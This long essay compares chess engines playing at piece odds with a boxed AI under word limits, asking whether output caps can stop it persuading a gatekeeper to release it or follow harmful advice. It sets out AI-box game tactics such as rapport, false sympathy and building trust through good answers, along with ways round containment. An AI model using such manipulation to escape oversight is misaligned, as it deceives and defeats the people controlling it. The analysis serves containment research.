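Nakamura is among the world's best players at blitz, in which each side has roughly three to five minutes for the game. *Finally, Hikaru vs LeelaKnightOdds match!* (Guier, 2025) quotes Kaufman's report of the first match. Nakamura planned to play three games, won the first, lost the next two and kept playing in the hope of a second win, but didn't get one. He was talking to an audience throughout and resigned some games early, so the score probably understates a little how well he could have done. But other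 players from the world's top 50 had done worse, scoring 4% over 80 games against the same version without a single win.

After that result, Nakamura expected a whole rook to make much more difference. *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* (Kaufman, 2025) reports that he lost the rook-odds match 9.5 to 4.5, even though he had the first move in eight of the fourteen games. Kaufman had upgraded the computer between the two matches, which probably helped Leela a little. The third match, at queen odds in bullet chess (about a minute a side), was a draw.

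Viewers noticed that Leela avoided exchanging pieces, the opposite of titotal's method. Kaufman explains that it is better to be behind 9 to 8 in material than 5 to 4, whoever the opponent is. While the human tries to simplify the position by exchanging pieces, Leela keeps the board crowded so that the human has more chances to make a mistake.

In March 2025, shortly after the new search came in, Kaufman estimated the Lichess blitz rating a human would need to score half the points against Leela in 5+3 games. With Leela moving first, it was 2550 at queen odds, 3050 at rook odds and 3200 at knight odds. Only a few people have Lichess blitz ratings above 3000, and Magnus Carlsen, the highest-rated player in the world, had 3131. So even Carlsen would be expected to score only about 40% with an extra knight. Kaufman thought that at queen odds a typical international master would score more than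 half the points and a typical FIDE master less than half.

Just over a year earlier, the estimate at queen odds had been 1800. Part of the difference comes from comparing rapid games with blitz, where the early knight-odds version did about 200 points better. Allowing for that, the engine improved by very roughly 550 points at queen odds.

In the March 2026 challenge, Leela gave up its queen and the human gave up a knight, a handicap between a rook and a queen. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026), by Kaufman, describes a $300 prize for the first strong titled player to win a series of 30 consecutive games within 16 hours. With three minutes per player and no added time, Leela scored over 86% in about 300 games, so Kaufman allowed players an extra second per move. Several grandmasters and nine international masters still fell short. Xiong, whose FIDE blitz rating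 is above 2700, had a losing record on the first day but eventually won 20 to 14. The runner-up, the international master Felix Xie, scored 25 to 32.

People needed more than 70 moves on average to beat Leela in that challenge. Leela often closed the position so that the human couldn't make progress without giving back some material, and players sometimes failed to win endings in which they were still a piece ahead. Kaufman then opened another challenge with two knights missing, and expected that only a player of about Xiong's class would win it, as before.

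### How much thinking time matters

Most of these results come from very fast games. In *Queen for Knight challenge*, the chess programmer Whittington (2026) complained that bullet and blitz prove nothing, because it is far too easy to overlook something obvious at those speeds. Whittington asked for games of half an hour or an hour. Kaufman replied that titled players won't play long games for small prizes, and that slow games make it easier to cheat undetected with another engine, but accepted the main point and recommended assuming that Leela's rating would be several hundred points lower at long time limits.

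Two results from January 2025 show how much thinking time matters. Caruana, then second in the world rankings, scored half a point in nine blitz games with an extra knight. Around the same time, Joel Benjamin, a lower-rated grandmaster, won a slow match at the same handicap. According to Kaufman's summary, quoted by Blass (2025) in *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match*, Benjamin's only wins were in the first two games. After three games, Kaufman let Leela search 30,000 nodes per move instead of 20,000, and it won one of the remaining games and drew the rest. With so few games, the improvement may be coincidence.

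The best evidence from slow games comes from an event on 29 November 2025, when strong players met at a chess club in Jerusalem to play Leela at 90 minutes plus 30 seconds per move. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* describes 38 games, 31 of them at rook odds. Players earned prize money for wins and draws, and the organisers could watch for cheating, so this was a stricter test than anonymous online play. Leela won 18 of the 31 rook-odds games, drew 8 and lost 5, while moving at blitz speed and playing up to 12 games at once on a single home computer.

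The humans who played at rook odds had an average FIDE rating of 2166. Leela scored 71% against them, which corresponds to a rating 155 points higher, so it performed at 2321, about the level of a FIDE master. With a sample of 31 games, the margin of error is about 100 to 140 points either way. Most of the players were between 12 and 23 years old and were probably improving faster than their official ratings, so Leela may have performed slightly above 2321.

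Leela Chess Zero also checked how accurately the humans had played, using Lichess's own measure. Nobody had won with an accuracy below 97%, and some players had lost with 92% and drawn with 94%. A score of 97% doesn't require near-perfect play, because Lichess marks a move down by how far it reduces the player's winning chances. Someone who starts far ahead and stays far ahead will score high almost automatically. The scores do show that none of the five winners let the advantage slip badly and then won it back. The losers mostly went wrong in complicated tactics that a master could usually work out with enough time.

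The same account compares these games with 59 rook-odds games, mostly at 3+2, against grandmasters from the world's top 50, whose ratings averaged 2714. Leela won 39, drew 11 and lost 9, for a performance rating of 2909. That is 588 points above its 2321 in the slower games, so a slow clock gave the human side about 600 points.

We can roughly check that figure another way. In a 60-move game, 3+2 gives each human 5 minutes and 90+30 gives 120 minutes, which is 24 times as long. Kaufman had estimated elsewhere that tripling a player's time adds about 200 points. A 24-fold increase is nearly three triplings, which would add about 580 points. The two figures agree more closely than we should expect, since the two sets of games involved quite different people, but both methods suggest a very large effect.

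Time helps the human so much because the human starts with a winning position and can win by playing carefully, which extra minutes make easier. Leela starts with a lost position, so more thinking can only help it set better traps, and until Joshi's change it didn't reliably do that.

Leela Chess Zero estimates from the Jerusalem games that the break-even rating in slow chess is about 2400 at rook odds and 2600 at knight odds, both on the FIDE scale. The event also led Kaufman to revise the traditional piece values. If the pawn in front of the king's bishop counts as 1, a knight in the starting position is worth about 3, a bishop 3.5, a rook 4 and a queen 8. The traditional values of 3, 3, 5 and 9 apply to endings, when the board is open. The revised values also fit titotal's results better. Two bishops are worth 7 and a rook 4, which is consistent with the wide gap between winning half the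 games and winning one in fifty.

### What online records leave out

Leela's handicap accounts passed a million games on Lichess in December 2025, about 698,000 of them at queen odds. The sample is large, but the players chose whom to play, how fast to play, and when to stop.

*Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, an analysis of games in which Leela starts without two or more pieces, suggests that the records overstate the engine's strength. People who start winning consistently get bored and move to a harder setting, while people who keep losing are intrigued and stay. Many also copy Leela's speed and play faster than they would against a human. A reader added that people resign positions they would normally play on, because the games are unrated and Leela always accepts a rematch. A few enthusiasts can also distort the figures, and one spike in the data came from a single user who had played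 more than a thousand games.

Other habits help the human player. Persistent players learn what works against this particular opponent. One with a Lichess blitz rating of about 2470 played some 70 games at queen odds until their score passed 50%, and Xiong credited practice against the queen-odds version for winning the 2026 challenge. A player who only wants a draw can often get one. Leela is configured for an opponent strong enough to score half the points, so it will accept a draw by repetition when the opening goes badly. In mid-2025 a forum member with a Lichess rating of 2082 closed the position against the rook-odds version and moved the king back and forth for dozens of moves. That player won none of 14 games but drew five, about the same rate of draws as Nakamura.

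These biases probably shift the online break-even ratings, perhaps by a couple of hundred points at the largest handicaps. They can't explain the matches in which a well-known player was trying to win and lost heavily.

### Where the decisive handicap lies

titotal was right that enough missing material beats any amount of skill. Leela had no way round this either. Even without a queen it needs the human to make mistakes, and Kaufman says that at full queen odds there usually has to be at least one fairly obvious blunder. With a slow clock, the best humans should have little trouble at rook odds. If the break-even rating is 2400, someone rated 2850 would be expected to score about 93%.

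The Stockfish games badly underestimated how well an engine can play without its queen. Without its queen, Stockfish performed 382 points below a player rated 1100, which is a rating of about 720. Leela without its queen breaks even at 5+3 with someone rated between 2300 and 2400 on the FIDE scale. Going from 5+3 to 90+30 gives the human about 15 times as long, or two and a half triplings, which should lower Leela's rating by about 500 points, to around 1850. That is still more than 1,100 points above Stockfish. The figure for slow play is an extrapolation from games with smaller handicaps, and a long match at queen odds could easily move it by a few hundred points, but that would be far too little to close the gap.

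Leela may still improve, because it learns from an average of many human players. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* suggests that a version that learned from one opponent's past games could predict that person's mistakes better, though the gain would probably be moderate.

With enough pieces gone, Leela loses to almost anyone. One person who had played perhaps 15 ordinary games of chess in their life lost several times to the queen-odds version and gave up. They later tried again with Leela missing both bishops and both knights, and won on the ninth attempt.

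## Does a word limit work like a missing piece?

A chess engine missing enough pieces will lose however well it plays. To apply this to a boxed AI, sceptics have to treat words as pieces, the gatekeeper as the opponent and release as checkmate. Some of these comparisons fit well, but others apply to only part of the danger.

| Chess | Boxed AI | Does the pair match? |
|---|---|---|
| Pieces | Words | Partly |
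| Moves | Messages | Partly |
| Opponent's blunders | Gatekeeper's errors | Yes, but the causes differ |
| Checkmate | Release | For the gatekeeper claim only |
| Exchanging pieces | Refusing topics | Partly |
| Thinking time | Time to consult others | Yes, and it probably helps more |

Taking away words must weaken a persuader eventually, just as taking away pieces weakens an engine. But a queen is worth about the same at the start of every game, whereas 500 words can be worth almost nothing or contain the formula for a drug. A daily word limit also resets every morning, while an engine that starts without its queen can only get one by promoting a pawn. The AI might even get the limit raised by convincing the engineer that a proper answer needs 5,000 words.

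Even in chess, the effect of a missing piece depends on the players. Without a queen, Stockfish played worse than a casual player, while Leela held its own against masters in fast games. The effect of a word limit would presumably also depend on the writer and the reader.

Messages resemble chess moves in that the two sides take turns and respond to each other, but Leela sees the whole board after every move, while the boxed AI sees only what the engineer types. It may never learn whether she found yesterday's message moving, suspicious or dull. A strict word limit makes this disadvantage worse, because the questions it could ask to find out also use up words.

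The comparison between a chess player's blunders and a gatekeeper's errors is closer, because a boxed AI, like Leela without its queen, depends on the other side's mistakes. But a chess player with an extra queen still has to find dozens of reasonable moves, while a gatekeeper can keep the box shut with one word. In that respect, guarding a box looks easier than chess and more like tic-tac-toe. *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023), from AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI may develop, gives tic-tac-toe as its example of a skill at which people are already nearly perfect. Almost everyone learns as a child how to force a draw, and no opponent, however clever, can prevent it.

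Gatekeepers in the role-playing games had an equally simple winning strategy, which was to keep saying no. Several abandoned it because, at least for a while, they no longer wanted to refuse. Chess players blunder because they miss something, and practically never because their opponent has convinced them that losing would be right. Resisting persuasion is therefore a different ability from the one that an extra queen supports, and we can learn little about it from skill at chess.

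Release, like checkmate, is a definite event that both sides recognise, so the comparison holds for the gatekeeper claim. It doesn't hold for the advice claim, because an engineer who has followed harmful advice may believe for months that it is working.

titotal beat Stockfish partly by exchanging pieces, which left the engine less to attack with. A gatekeeper can do something similar by refusing to discuss certain subjects, such as the AI's feelings, her own family or the network cable. Each refusal removes one line of attack. But she can't refuse to discuss chemistry, because she came for the treatment. The subjects she has to leave open are the ones through which bad advice would arrive, so refusing topics protects her better against release than against a poisoned recipe.

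Extra time helps the defender in both settings. A slow clock was worth roughly 600 rating points to the humans who played Leela at rook odds, and they had to think alone. The engineer can consider a request overnight and also show it to colleagues. Every colleague who reads the AI's own words is another person it might persuade, though the engineer could give them a summary instead.

A laboratory could go further and require a colleague's agreement before anyone connects the cable. *When will AI surpass us at being limited?* (Grace, 2026) points out that being unable to give the other party everything it wants can help in a negotiation. An AI would gain less by persuading an engineer who can't connect the cable alone. Chess has no equivalent, because players can't make themselves unable to blunder.

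### Five levels of persuasion

The economist Bryan Caplan is confident that no intelligence in the universe could find ten words that would make him kill himself. Few people would disagree, but the example combines a very tight cap with about the most extreme request there is. There is a great deal of room between that and selling someone a car. One sceptical scheme divides the possibilities into five levels:

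1. *Subhuman.* The AI can convince people of some things, especially a well-supported idea that it is explaining, but does worse than a good salesman or a close friend.
2. *Ordinary human.* It does about as well as a friend who really wants something, or the best car salesman at the local dealership.
3. *Charismatic leader.* It matches the most persuasive people in history, and can get someone to devote their life to a cause they would not otherwise have chosen.
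4. *Hypnotic.* It goes well beyond those people, though not without limit. It might do this by tailoring a charismatic leader's appeal to each member of a huge crowd, or by getting one individual to act far out of character through means that nobody can follow.
5. *Arbitrary control.* It can trigger any action that the listener's body can perform. It makes a noise like a dial-up modem, and the listener's arm moves an inch to the left.

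The scheme's author would be surprised by anything above the crowd version of level 4, and very surprised by level 5. That is a high limit for a sceptic to set, because superpersuasion begins at level 4. The author guesses that the crowd version is possible and could be quite frightening. But a boxed AI with one gatekeeper has no crowd to persuade, which on this view leaves it at level 3.

Level 3 may be enough, since only the universal claim needs anything like level 5. The gatekeeper claim could be true at level 3, or even at level 2, because the people who won the role-playing games as the AI were not known for their charisma. The advice claim may need no more than level 1, which includes explaining a treatment that looks sound.

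### Reasons to expect a ceiling

One argument for a low ceiling on persuasion is that people know what they are talking to. Early films of an approaching train supposedly made audiences duck, but better cameras never made audiences flee, because people know they are in a cinema. A mother can persuade her son to send flowers on Mother's Day, and she will be hurt if he doesn't, but he can close the laptop on a chatbot. Copying what something does is also much easier than making the copy indistinguishable from the original. Toy money, for example, is easy to tell from real banknotes. An AI that had to pass for a friend might give itself away through any of many small differences.

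A commenter on *Slightly super persuasion will do* adds that the same words work differently when they come from a large, frightening man, a small child or an AI. But the AI in the locked room is openly an AI. The engineer consults it because it knows more chemistry than she does, so knowing that it is an AI may make its advice more persuasive to her.

A second argument is that much human persuasion consists of giving people what they want, and an AI cannot by intelligence alone provide money, romance or a seat beside someone important. If most persuasion depends on such exchanges, eloquence alone won't achieve much. But a capable AI can offer answers. Someone who has run their life on its advice for a year and done well has a better reason to listen to it than to any salesman. A word limit restricts what the AI can offer, since a short message can hold only so much useful advice.

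Charismatic leaders in history also had help from their circumstances. Rasputin gained influence over the Russian imperial couple largely because they believed he could heal their haemophiliac son, and stronger-willed people later murdered him. Personality cults have relied on posters on every street corner, which a boxed AI can't put up. These examples are a good reason to doubt that charisma works on everyone, but they are less reassuring about a particular gatekeeper. If the engineer had a sick child and the AI might know how to treat the illness, the AI would be in much the same position as Rasputin. Her employer could at least avoid that situation by choosing a gatekeeper who doesn't have a sick child.

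Hypnosis suggests another sort of limit, since it seems to need a suggestible person who is willing to go along. Hypnotists apparently can't make people do some things, such as harm themselves. Similarly, car sellers routinely persuade people who want a car but can almost never persuade someone who doesn't. If persuasion generally works like this, a persuader could improve enormously with willing listeners and still make no progress with the rest. Controlling whole populations through behavioural science also proved too difficult, though the psychologist B. F. Skinner had expected it to become common and dangerous.

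Believers in superpersuasion reply that even the best human persuaders each use a limited set of methods. A preacher wins over some people and a confidence trickster wins over others, and most people may be open to somebody. An AI that had mastered all of these styles and picked the right one for each listener would be more persuasive than any individual human, without inventing anything new. Sceptics doubt how much such tailoring would add, because advertisers and churches already divide their audiences into groups, and going beyond about 100 types of person may bring little benefit. But if 100 types cover nearly everyone, the AI needs to learn very little about the engineer before it can choose an approach, and a limit on how much it can write hardly prevents it from reading what she writes.

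A persuader can't see much of the listener's mind, either. Two computers can display the same picture while one runs Windows and the other Linux, and an attack that works on one will generally fail on the other. An AI that sees only a gatekeeper's typed replies may never find the ten words that would work on this person alone, and may have to rely on crude approaches that sometimes work, such as offering a million pounds. This is a strong argument against level 5. Text on a screen is far less precise than the method scientists have used to trigger and suppress seizures in rats, which required making particular neurons sensitive to light and shining light directly on the exposed brain.

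### Are minds like weather?

AI Impacts offers a more technical reason to expect a ceiling. Some systems are chaotic, meaning that tiny differences in their starting state grow until any forecast becomes useless. Pinball is a standard example. According to *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence*, a reply to arguments of this kind, uncertainty about the ball's position grows about fivefold each time it hits a disk. Ten hits multiply it by 5¹⁰, or nearly ten million, so an error of a billionth of a metre becomes an error of about a centimetre. Measuring the ball a thousand times more precisely would extend the forecast by only about four hits.

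AI Impacts estimates that chaos among neurons typically makes uncertainty grow about 2.7-fold, the equivalent of one hit, in less than a second. If this applies to the processes that decide what a person does next, a perfect copy of the engineer's brain would stop matching the original almost at once. A scan a thousand times better would keep the copy matching for less than seven seconds longer.

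If the AI could not simulate its gatekeeper accurately, an obvious plan for superpersuasion would fail. One commenter on *Slightly super persuasion will do* suggests simulating the listener, trying many arguments on the simulation and sending the one that works, which turns persuasion into a search problem much like chess. The threat to torture copies of the gatekeeper would also be weaker, since the copies would not be good enough to make the gatekeeper wonder whether they were one. AI Impacts thinks the limit on persuasion may be fairly low, and suggests checking the most effective brainwashing that humans have managed, but had not yet done so.

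The evidence from real brains is mixed. AI Impacts' *Chaos in Humans* (2023) finds both chaotic and orderly behaviour at almost every scale, from single neurons to traffic jams. Whole-brain electrical recordings are clearly chaotic during epileptic seizures, but researchers disagree about whether normal activity is chaotic. In rabbits, neurons that process smell normally fire chaotically, but when the rabbit meets a smell it has learned, they settle into a regular pattern specific to that smell. A familiar stimulus can therefore make a chaotic system predictable, which counts against the sceptic's argument.

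*Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* objects that if chaos made planning impossible, humans couldn't plan either. A sceptic has to show that people have already found nearly all the useful regularities in human behaviour, which no theorem about pinball does. Forecasters can't predict the temperature at noon three weeks from now, but they know that January will be colder than July, and salespeople rely on similarly general knowledge about their customers.

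People can also steer a system without predicting its behavior. Rapidly vibrating a double pendulum, a textbook chaotic system, can keep it upright. A commenter on *Superintelligence is not omniscience* notes that expert pinball players keep the ball away from parts of the table where its path becomes unpredictable. A boxed AI could likewise avoid strange sentences with uncertain effects, and give the engineer useful answers every day until she is in the habit of following them.

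But steering takes frequent corrections, so a cap does handicap it. AI Impacts says that anyone controlling the weather would have to adjust their methods daily. *Chaos in Humans* estimates that complete control of a brain would take more than one correction a second, some of them at microscopic points inside the skull. An AI that sends one message a day can't make corrections nearly that often. So chaos is a strong argument against level 5 and probably against one-sentence hypnosis, but it has almost no bearing on levels 1 to 3.

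### Feats that sounded impossible

People who expect a superintelligence to get past a gatekeeper distrust arguments that limits would stop it. They point out that people regularly call things impossible that clever humans have already done, often under severe restrictions.

Security researchers have recovered a secret 378-bit key from a Samsung phone by filming the power light on a pair of speakers plugged into the same USB hub as the phone. The light flickers because encryption draws slightly different amounts of power from moment to moment. A phone camera records each frame line by line, so it can catch changes much faster than its frame rate suggests. Other researchers have made a computer with no network connection transmit radio signals to a nearby mobile phone, using only the way it accessed its own memory.

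An attack called Rowhammer comes closest to the question of persuasion. Suppose a mathematician proves that a program can never write to a certain part of memory. Even a valid proof may fail to protect that memory, because reading neighbouring cells very rapidly can disturb the electrical charge in the protected ones, which the proof assumed wouldn't happen.

Believers suspect that a person who relies on saying no is making the same mistake. That person expects the AI to present arguments and plans to reject them, but an AI might treat the brain as a physical system with many moving parts and look for a way to influence it without winning an argument. It could even benefit from the refusal. A gatekeeper who proudly concludes that no message could affect them may also decide that it is safe to keep chatting as long as the conversation is pleasant. The AI would want them to believe this, and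 they would feel more independent because they had decided it themselves.

This is a good answer to anyone who says "I can't think how it would do it, so it can't", but it is much weaker evidence that superpersuasion exists. The light and the radio signals show how hard it is to isolate a machine physically, which is a separate problem from protecting the person who reads its messages. Each attack also depended on outside help, since the radio trick needed a hacked phone nearby and the camera trick needed the phone to go on using its key for about an hour. Most importantly, the researchers could buy the same model of device, test it in a laboratory and fail as often as they liked, but there is no second copy of the engineer to test arguments on.

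Lists of surprising successes also leave out the ideas that failed. Believers accept that some limits are real, and many of them doubt that any intelligence could travel faster than light. But without knowing how many clever ideas failed, we can't tell whether getting this gatekeeper to open the box in 500 words is more like reading a key from a flickering light or traveling faster than light.

The history of chess odds gives the believers better support, because it includes a prediction that was later tested. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* used the example of playing chess without a queen to argue that "Superintelligence is not omnipotence". That principle still stands, but Leela's results in fast games have since shown that the estimate behind the example was far too low.

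### Differences that help the AI, and differences that help the gatekeeper

The rules of chess define every legal move, so Stockfish can't edit the board, bribe the arbiter or ask a spectator for help. Conversation has no such limits, so a boxed AI may find a move its designers never considered, such as asking the engineer to read a harmless-looking paragraph aloud at a conference. titotal notes that a 30% advantage in numbers is far less decisive in war than 30% more material is in chess, and that generals have often won while heavily outnumbered. A commenter on titotal's account adds that strategy games often give the computer extra resources at the hardest settings, and good human players still beat it.

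The people outside the box also benefit from the lack of fixed rules. A chess player who starts losing to Leela can't remove another of its rooks, but a worried laboratory can cut the cap from 500 words to 50, replace the engineer or switch off the power. titotal thinks the imbalance of resources could become overwhelming if humans catch a dangerous AI early. Another commenter objects that detecting deceit is a contest of intelligence too, and that an AI that expected such measures would avoid giving anyone a reason to worry.

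The engineer can leave the room, whereas a chess player has to move when their turn comes, even if every move makes things worse. This is probably the largest advantage that a gatekeeper has over a chess player, and the role-playing games removed it by making the gatekeeper stay and talk. But the laboratory built the AI to use it. If the engineer leaves whenever the AI says something interesting, she might as well not have it, and colleagues waiting for the treatment will object. The freedom to leave therefore helps less when the laboratory badly needs the AI's answers.

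Chess also differs because nothing in it can be good for both players, whereas the engineer and the AI may both want her to receive a working treatment, at least for now. The AI can improve its position by earning trust with good answers, and Leela can't do anything like that. A player who had given Leela's opponent excellent advice for three months before the game might find it much easier to win.

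The role of practice is harder to assess. Leela learned to play from behind in hundreds of thousands of games against programs that imitated human players, and losing a game had no consequences. A boxed AI may get only a few attempts on real people, and one clumsy attempt could end the project. Some sceptics add that nobody can score a persuasive message as easily and reliably as a chess game or a mathematical proof, so training can't improve persuasion as quickly. However, a language model has read a great many sermons, sales letters, confessions and accounts of fraud. These record what people said and often what happened next, although seldom why a particular listener gave in.

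The imitation humans also weaken the argument from chaos. They don't simulate anybody's brain, yet practising against them made Leela a much more dangerous opponent. A confined AI could in principle practise persuasion on other language models in the same way. Those models would miss whatever is unusual about the engineer, but Leela's training partners also miss whatever is unusual about a particular grandmaster, and Leela still beats grandmasters when it starts without a knight.

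Training for the handicap matters too. A model trained mainly on long, friendly conversations may be as badly prepared for a strict word limit as Stockfish was for playing without a queen. Even if that model persuades hardly anyone in 500 words, one trained for the limit might do far better. Clark (2026) reports in the AI research newsletter *Import AI 462* that AI systems now out-persuade expert humans in text, although the humans can match them when researchers artificially constrain the AI. So handicaps do affect persuasion, at least for systems not specially trained to overcome them.

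Finally, a chess player knows that a game is in progress and who the opponent is, while the engineer may think she is reading a chemistry report. If she doesn't suspect a contest, she won't use her advantages. This favours the AI, especially when the danger lies in its advice. Warning her partly solves the problem, but she still has to decide which of many ordinary sentences to suspect.

### How large a handicap is enough?

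Writing the comparison as a formula exposes a weak point in the sceptic's case. Let S be the AI's skill at persuasion, G the gatekeeper's resistance and H the cost of the output cap, all in rating points. If conversations followed the Elo formula, the chance of release would be

P = 1 / (1 + 10^((G + H − S)/400))

A large enough S will overcome any fixed handicap H. An AI whose skill exceeds G + H by 800 points gets out 99% of the time. Such a handicap would therefore protect the gatekeeper only against AIs below a certain level of skill. The sceptic needs a handicap that no amount of skill can make up for.

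With some chess handicaps, no amount of skill is enough to win on the board. A lone king, for example, can never give checkmate. The equivalent for a boxed AI is being allowed to send nothing at all, in which case it couldn't persuade anyone but would also be useless. An engine playing without its queen can still win, but only if its opponent makes mistakes, so its chances depend on how bad those mistakes are and how well it can provoke them.

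Any word limit that leaves the AI useful is a handicap like a missing queen, because the AI can still send something that somebody will read and perhaps act on. Chess gives some reason to hope that such a limit could be strict enough. A near-beginner eventually beat Leela when it played without its bishops and knights, although it still had a queen, two rooks and plenty of legal ways to win. Similarly, a gatekeeper who is free to refuse and has time to think and colleagues to ask might be able to resist an AI that can send only a few sentences a day to argue for its release.

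But a laboratory can't work out from chess how few sentences that is. The first estimates in chess were badly wrong, even though players could count the pieces and replay the games. Nobody knows how many words correspond to a missing piece, or whether there is a single conversion rate. A 500-word limit could be as small a handicap as a missing pawn or as large as a missing army, depending on what 500 words can lead a reader to do.

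## What an AI could do with 500 words, one sentence or one bit

A word limit can't be converted into a fixed number of chess pieces, but we can measure how much information it lets through. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, asked people to guess printed English one letter at a time. They guessed right so often that he estimated ordinary prose carries roughly one bit per letter. An average word and the space after it are about six characters, so 500 words carry about 3,000 bits. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible messages, so the confined AI can choose among about 2³⁰⁰⁰, or 10⁹⁰⁰, texts that read like English.

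| Output cap | Information | Possible messages |
|---|---|---|
| 500 words | 3,000 bits | about 10⁹⁰⁰ |
| One long sentence (560 characters) | 560 bits | about 10¹⁷⁰ |
| Ten words | 60 bits | about 10¹⁸ |
| One item from a list of 1,024 | 10 bits | 1,024 |
| Yes or no | 1 bit | 2 |

The first three rows assume that the model writes normal English. An output of 3,000 arbitrary letters and spaces could carry about 14,000 bits. The engineer couldn't read it, but a program on her computer might, so a laboratory that wants a limit in bits has to restrict the format as well as the length.

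### Why none of the 10⁹⁰⁰ texts may work

The number of possible texts doesn't determine how persuasive the best one is, so there may be none that would open the box. Suppose that no 500-word text has more than a one in a thousand chance of getting this engineer to plug in the cable. Then an AI that searched all 10⁹⁰⁰ of them perfectly would still have at most a one in a thousand chance of succeeding. Similarly, a lone king on an empty chessboard can take more than 10⁸⁰ different routes in a hundred moves, and none of them gives checkmate.

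Even if a working text exists, the AI has to pick it out without trying it on the engineer first, so what it knows about her matters a great deal. Imagine four equally common kinds of gatekeeper and four messages, each of which works on 40% of a different kind and on nobody else. An AI that can't tell the kinds apart has a 10% chance of success, whichever message it sends. Knowing which kind it faces raises that chance to 40% and takes only two bits of information, which the engineer's own questions could easily supply.

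Tuxedage, who played the AI in several of the role-playing games, came to a similar view from experience. Tuxedage doubted that any easy trigger works on everyone, but thought a particular opponent might have a difficult one, which the AI player had to find. Before the first game, Tuxedage studied the gatekeeper's personality and questioned the gatekeeper's acquaintances, but still lost. A boxed AI can't question the engineer's friends, though it may have read things she posted online.

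### What a cap takes away

That first game, which lasted five hours and ran to about 14,000 words, shows how much a persuader normally does with a long conversation. The gatekeeper, MixedNuts, had given Tuxedage a 3% chance of winning. MixedNuts didn't let the AI out, but reported that they would probably have lost if the players hadn't been typing in a chat channel. Tuxedage later advised AI players to begin by building rapport, make the gatekeeper genuinely like them, and share false personal details to win sympathy. Tuxedage also advised them to drop any technique that isn't working and press hard on one that is.

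Nearly all of this depends on seeing how the other person responds, which a single 500-word message doesn't allow. The AI also has to answer the engineer's objections before she makes them. Every answer to an objection she didn't have uses up words, and may give her a new reason to refuse. (Experiments comparing conversations with fixed messages, covered in the next section, give some idea of how much this costs a persuader.)

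A cap of 500 words a day is much looser than a single message of 500 words, because the AI can learn from each day's replies and correct its mistakes in the next message.

A word limit restricts rapport much more than it restricts facts and offers. The AI can still name a compound, describe a test that would confirm its answer, promise a second cure in return for more words, or end with a question that the engineer will think about all evening. A correct formula is just as useful when it comes from a stranger, provided the engineer can check it. The limit should therefore protect her more against being talked into releasing the AI than against bad advice.

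### One sentence

In Yudkowsky's harder version of the AI-box game, the AI player gets only one sentence. His rules are quoted in *AI box*, a discussion thread about this version. The gatekeeper can win at any time by typing "AI DESTROYED", and has told their friends that they will do so as soon as the game starts. The AI player can prepare the sentence in advance and send it before the gatekeeper can type. Yudkowsky thought he would have a decent chance if the stakes were large enough to make him play again, at least against someone who believed they could keep a superhuman AI in a box.

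A commenter, apparently the LessWrong member Alicorn, looked up the chat system's message limit and found it was about four tweets, or 560 characters at the time. The commenter thought this might be too short for superintelligence to help enough, and argued that some such threshold must exist because even the most convincing single character won't convince anyone of much.

This seems right for a gatekeeper who has decided to refuse. But the argument doesn't establish where the threshold is, and the threshold depends on how the reader uses the message. If the engineer has just asked a yes-or-no question, "Y" is a complete answer, and she may act on it.

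Another commenter, replying to Tuxedage, argued that the one-sentence limit hardly restricts the AI player, because the gatekeeper has to take in the opening line at a glance and a longer one wouldn't help. And if the gatekeeper doesn't destroy the AI at once, they have missed the moment when they had committed to doing so, and the AI player has much more time. The rules do let an AI player who survives the first sentence write more.

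The first sentence therefore only has to make the gatekeeper want to read a second one, which is much easier than getting the AI released. Alicorn expected curiosity to be the most likely reason for a gatekeeper to lose, and thought it would be harder to resist in a game with little at stake than with the world at stake. If each sentence had a 90% chance of keeping the gatekeeper reading, the AI player would get through 20 sentences about 12% of the time (0.9²⁰). Under a hard cap of one sentence, the AI player couldn't send a second even if the gatekeeper wanted to read it.

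People in the *AI box* thread tried out opening lines on each other, and most got the AI destroyed. One reader found a childlike AI's plea to its "Daddy" so creepy that they would have destroyed the AI without hesitating. The most successful line came from an imagined AI that used its last words to pass on useful information and didn't ask for anything. One reader couldn't think how to criticize this approach and didn't destroy the AI, though they still wouldn't let it out. Another reader destroyed it because even considering advice from a possibly hostile superintelligence seemed too risky.

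These reactions are weak evidence about real gatekeepers, since the readers were amusing themselves and human amateurs wrote the lines. Still, it is worrying that the most successful line was also the one best suited to delivering harmful advice. A helpful message isn't good evidence that an AI is friendly because, as another participant noted, an unfriendly AI would say whatever it thought people expected from a friendly one.

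### Ten words

Caplan's denial that any ten words could make him kill himself comes from an interview with Rob Wiblin on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation. Wiblin had just granted that there are limits to how well even a superintelligence could predict and manipulate people, though nobody knows where they are. Caplan agreed and gave the ten words as an example, adding, "Words don't work that way." Wiblin agreed and moved on to the danger of AIs outnumbering people, so the remark was an aside, and Caplan offered no further argument for it.

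Caplan had recently been wrong about what AI could do, but that gives us little reason to doubt him about the ten words. He had dismissed the technology as vaporware (a product announced but never delivered), and GPT-3 got a D on his labour economics exam. Three months later GPT-4 got an A, which astonished him. The exam tested the AI's ability, whereas his claim is about how a reader responds, and a better writer doesn't make the reader easier to persuade.

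Short messages can make people do drastic things. "The building is on fire" will empty an office in five words, because everyone in it already wants to stay alive and believes the speaker might know. But Caplan chose an act that goes against nearly everything he wants, so no fact that fits into ten words is likely to persuade him to do it.

Plugging in a cable is different, because the engineer may want a cure, worry about a rival laboratory, or feel sorry for the model, so some facts would make her consider it. But she would have to believe those facts from ten words on a screen, which probably rules out most of them. Bad advice is far easier to fit in, since ten words are plenty to name a compound and a dose, which is what she asked for. So even if we accept Caplan's claim about himself, we learn little about whether an AI could persuade someone to release it, and almost nothing about whether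 it could get someone to follow bad advice.

### Choosing from a fixed list

A laboratory can decide in advance what the AI is allowed to say, instead of limiting the number of words. The idea grew out of work on oracle AI, which people hope to control by making answers its only outlet. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom analysed this approach in *Thinking inside the box* (2012). The main objection is that answers affect the world too. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) cites the earlier paper for the danger that an oracle could manipulate its users, or give answers whose side effects eventually lead to its release.

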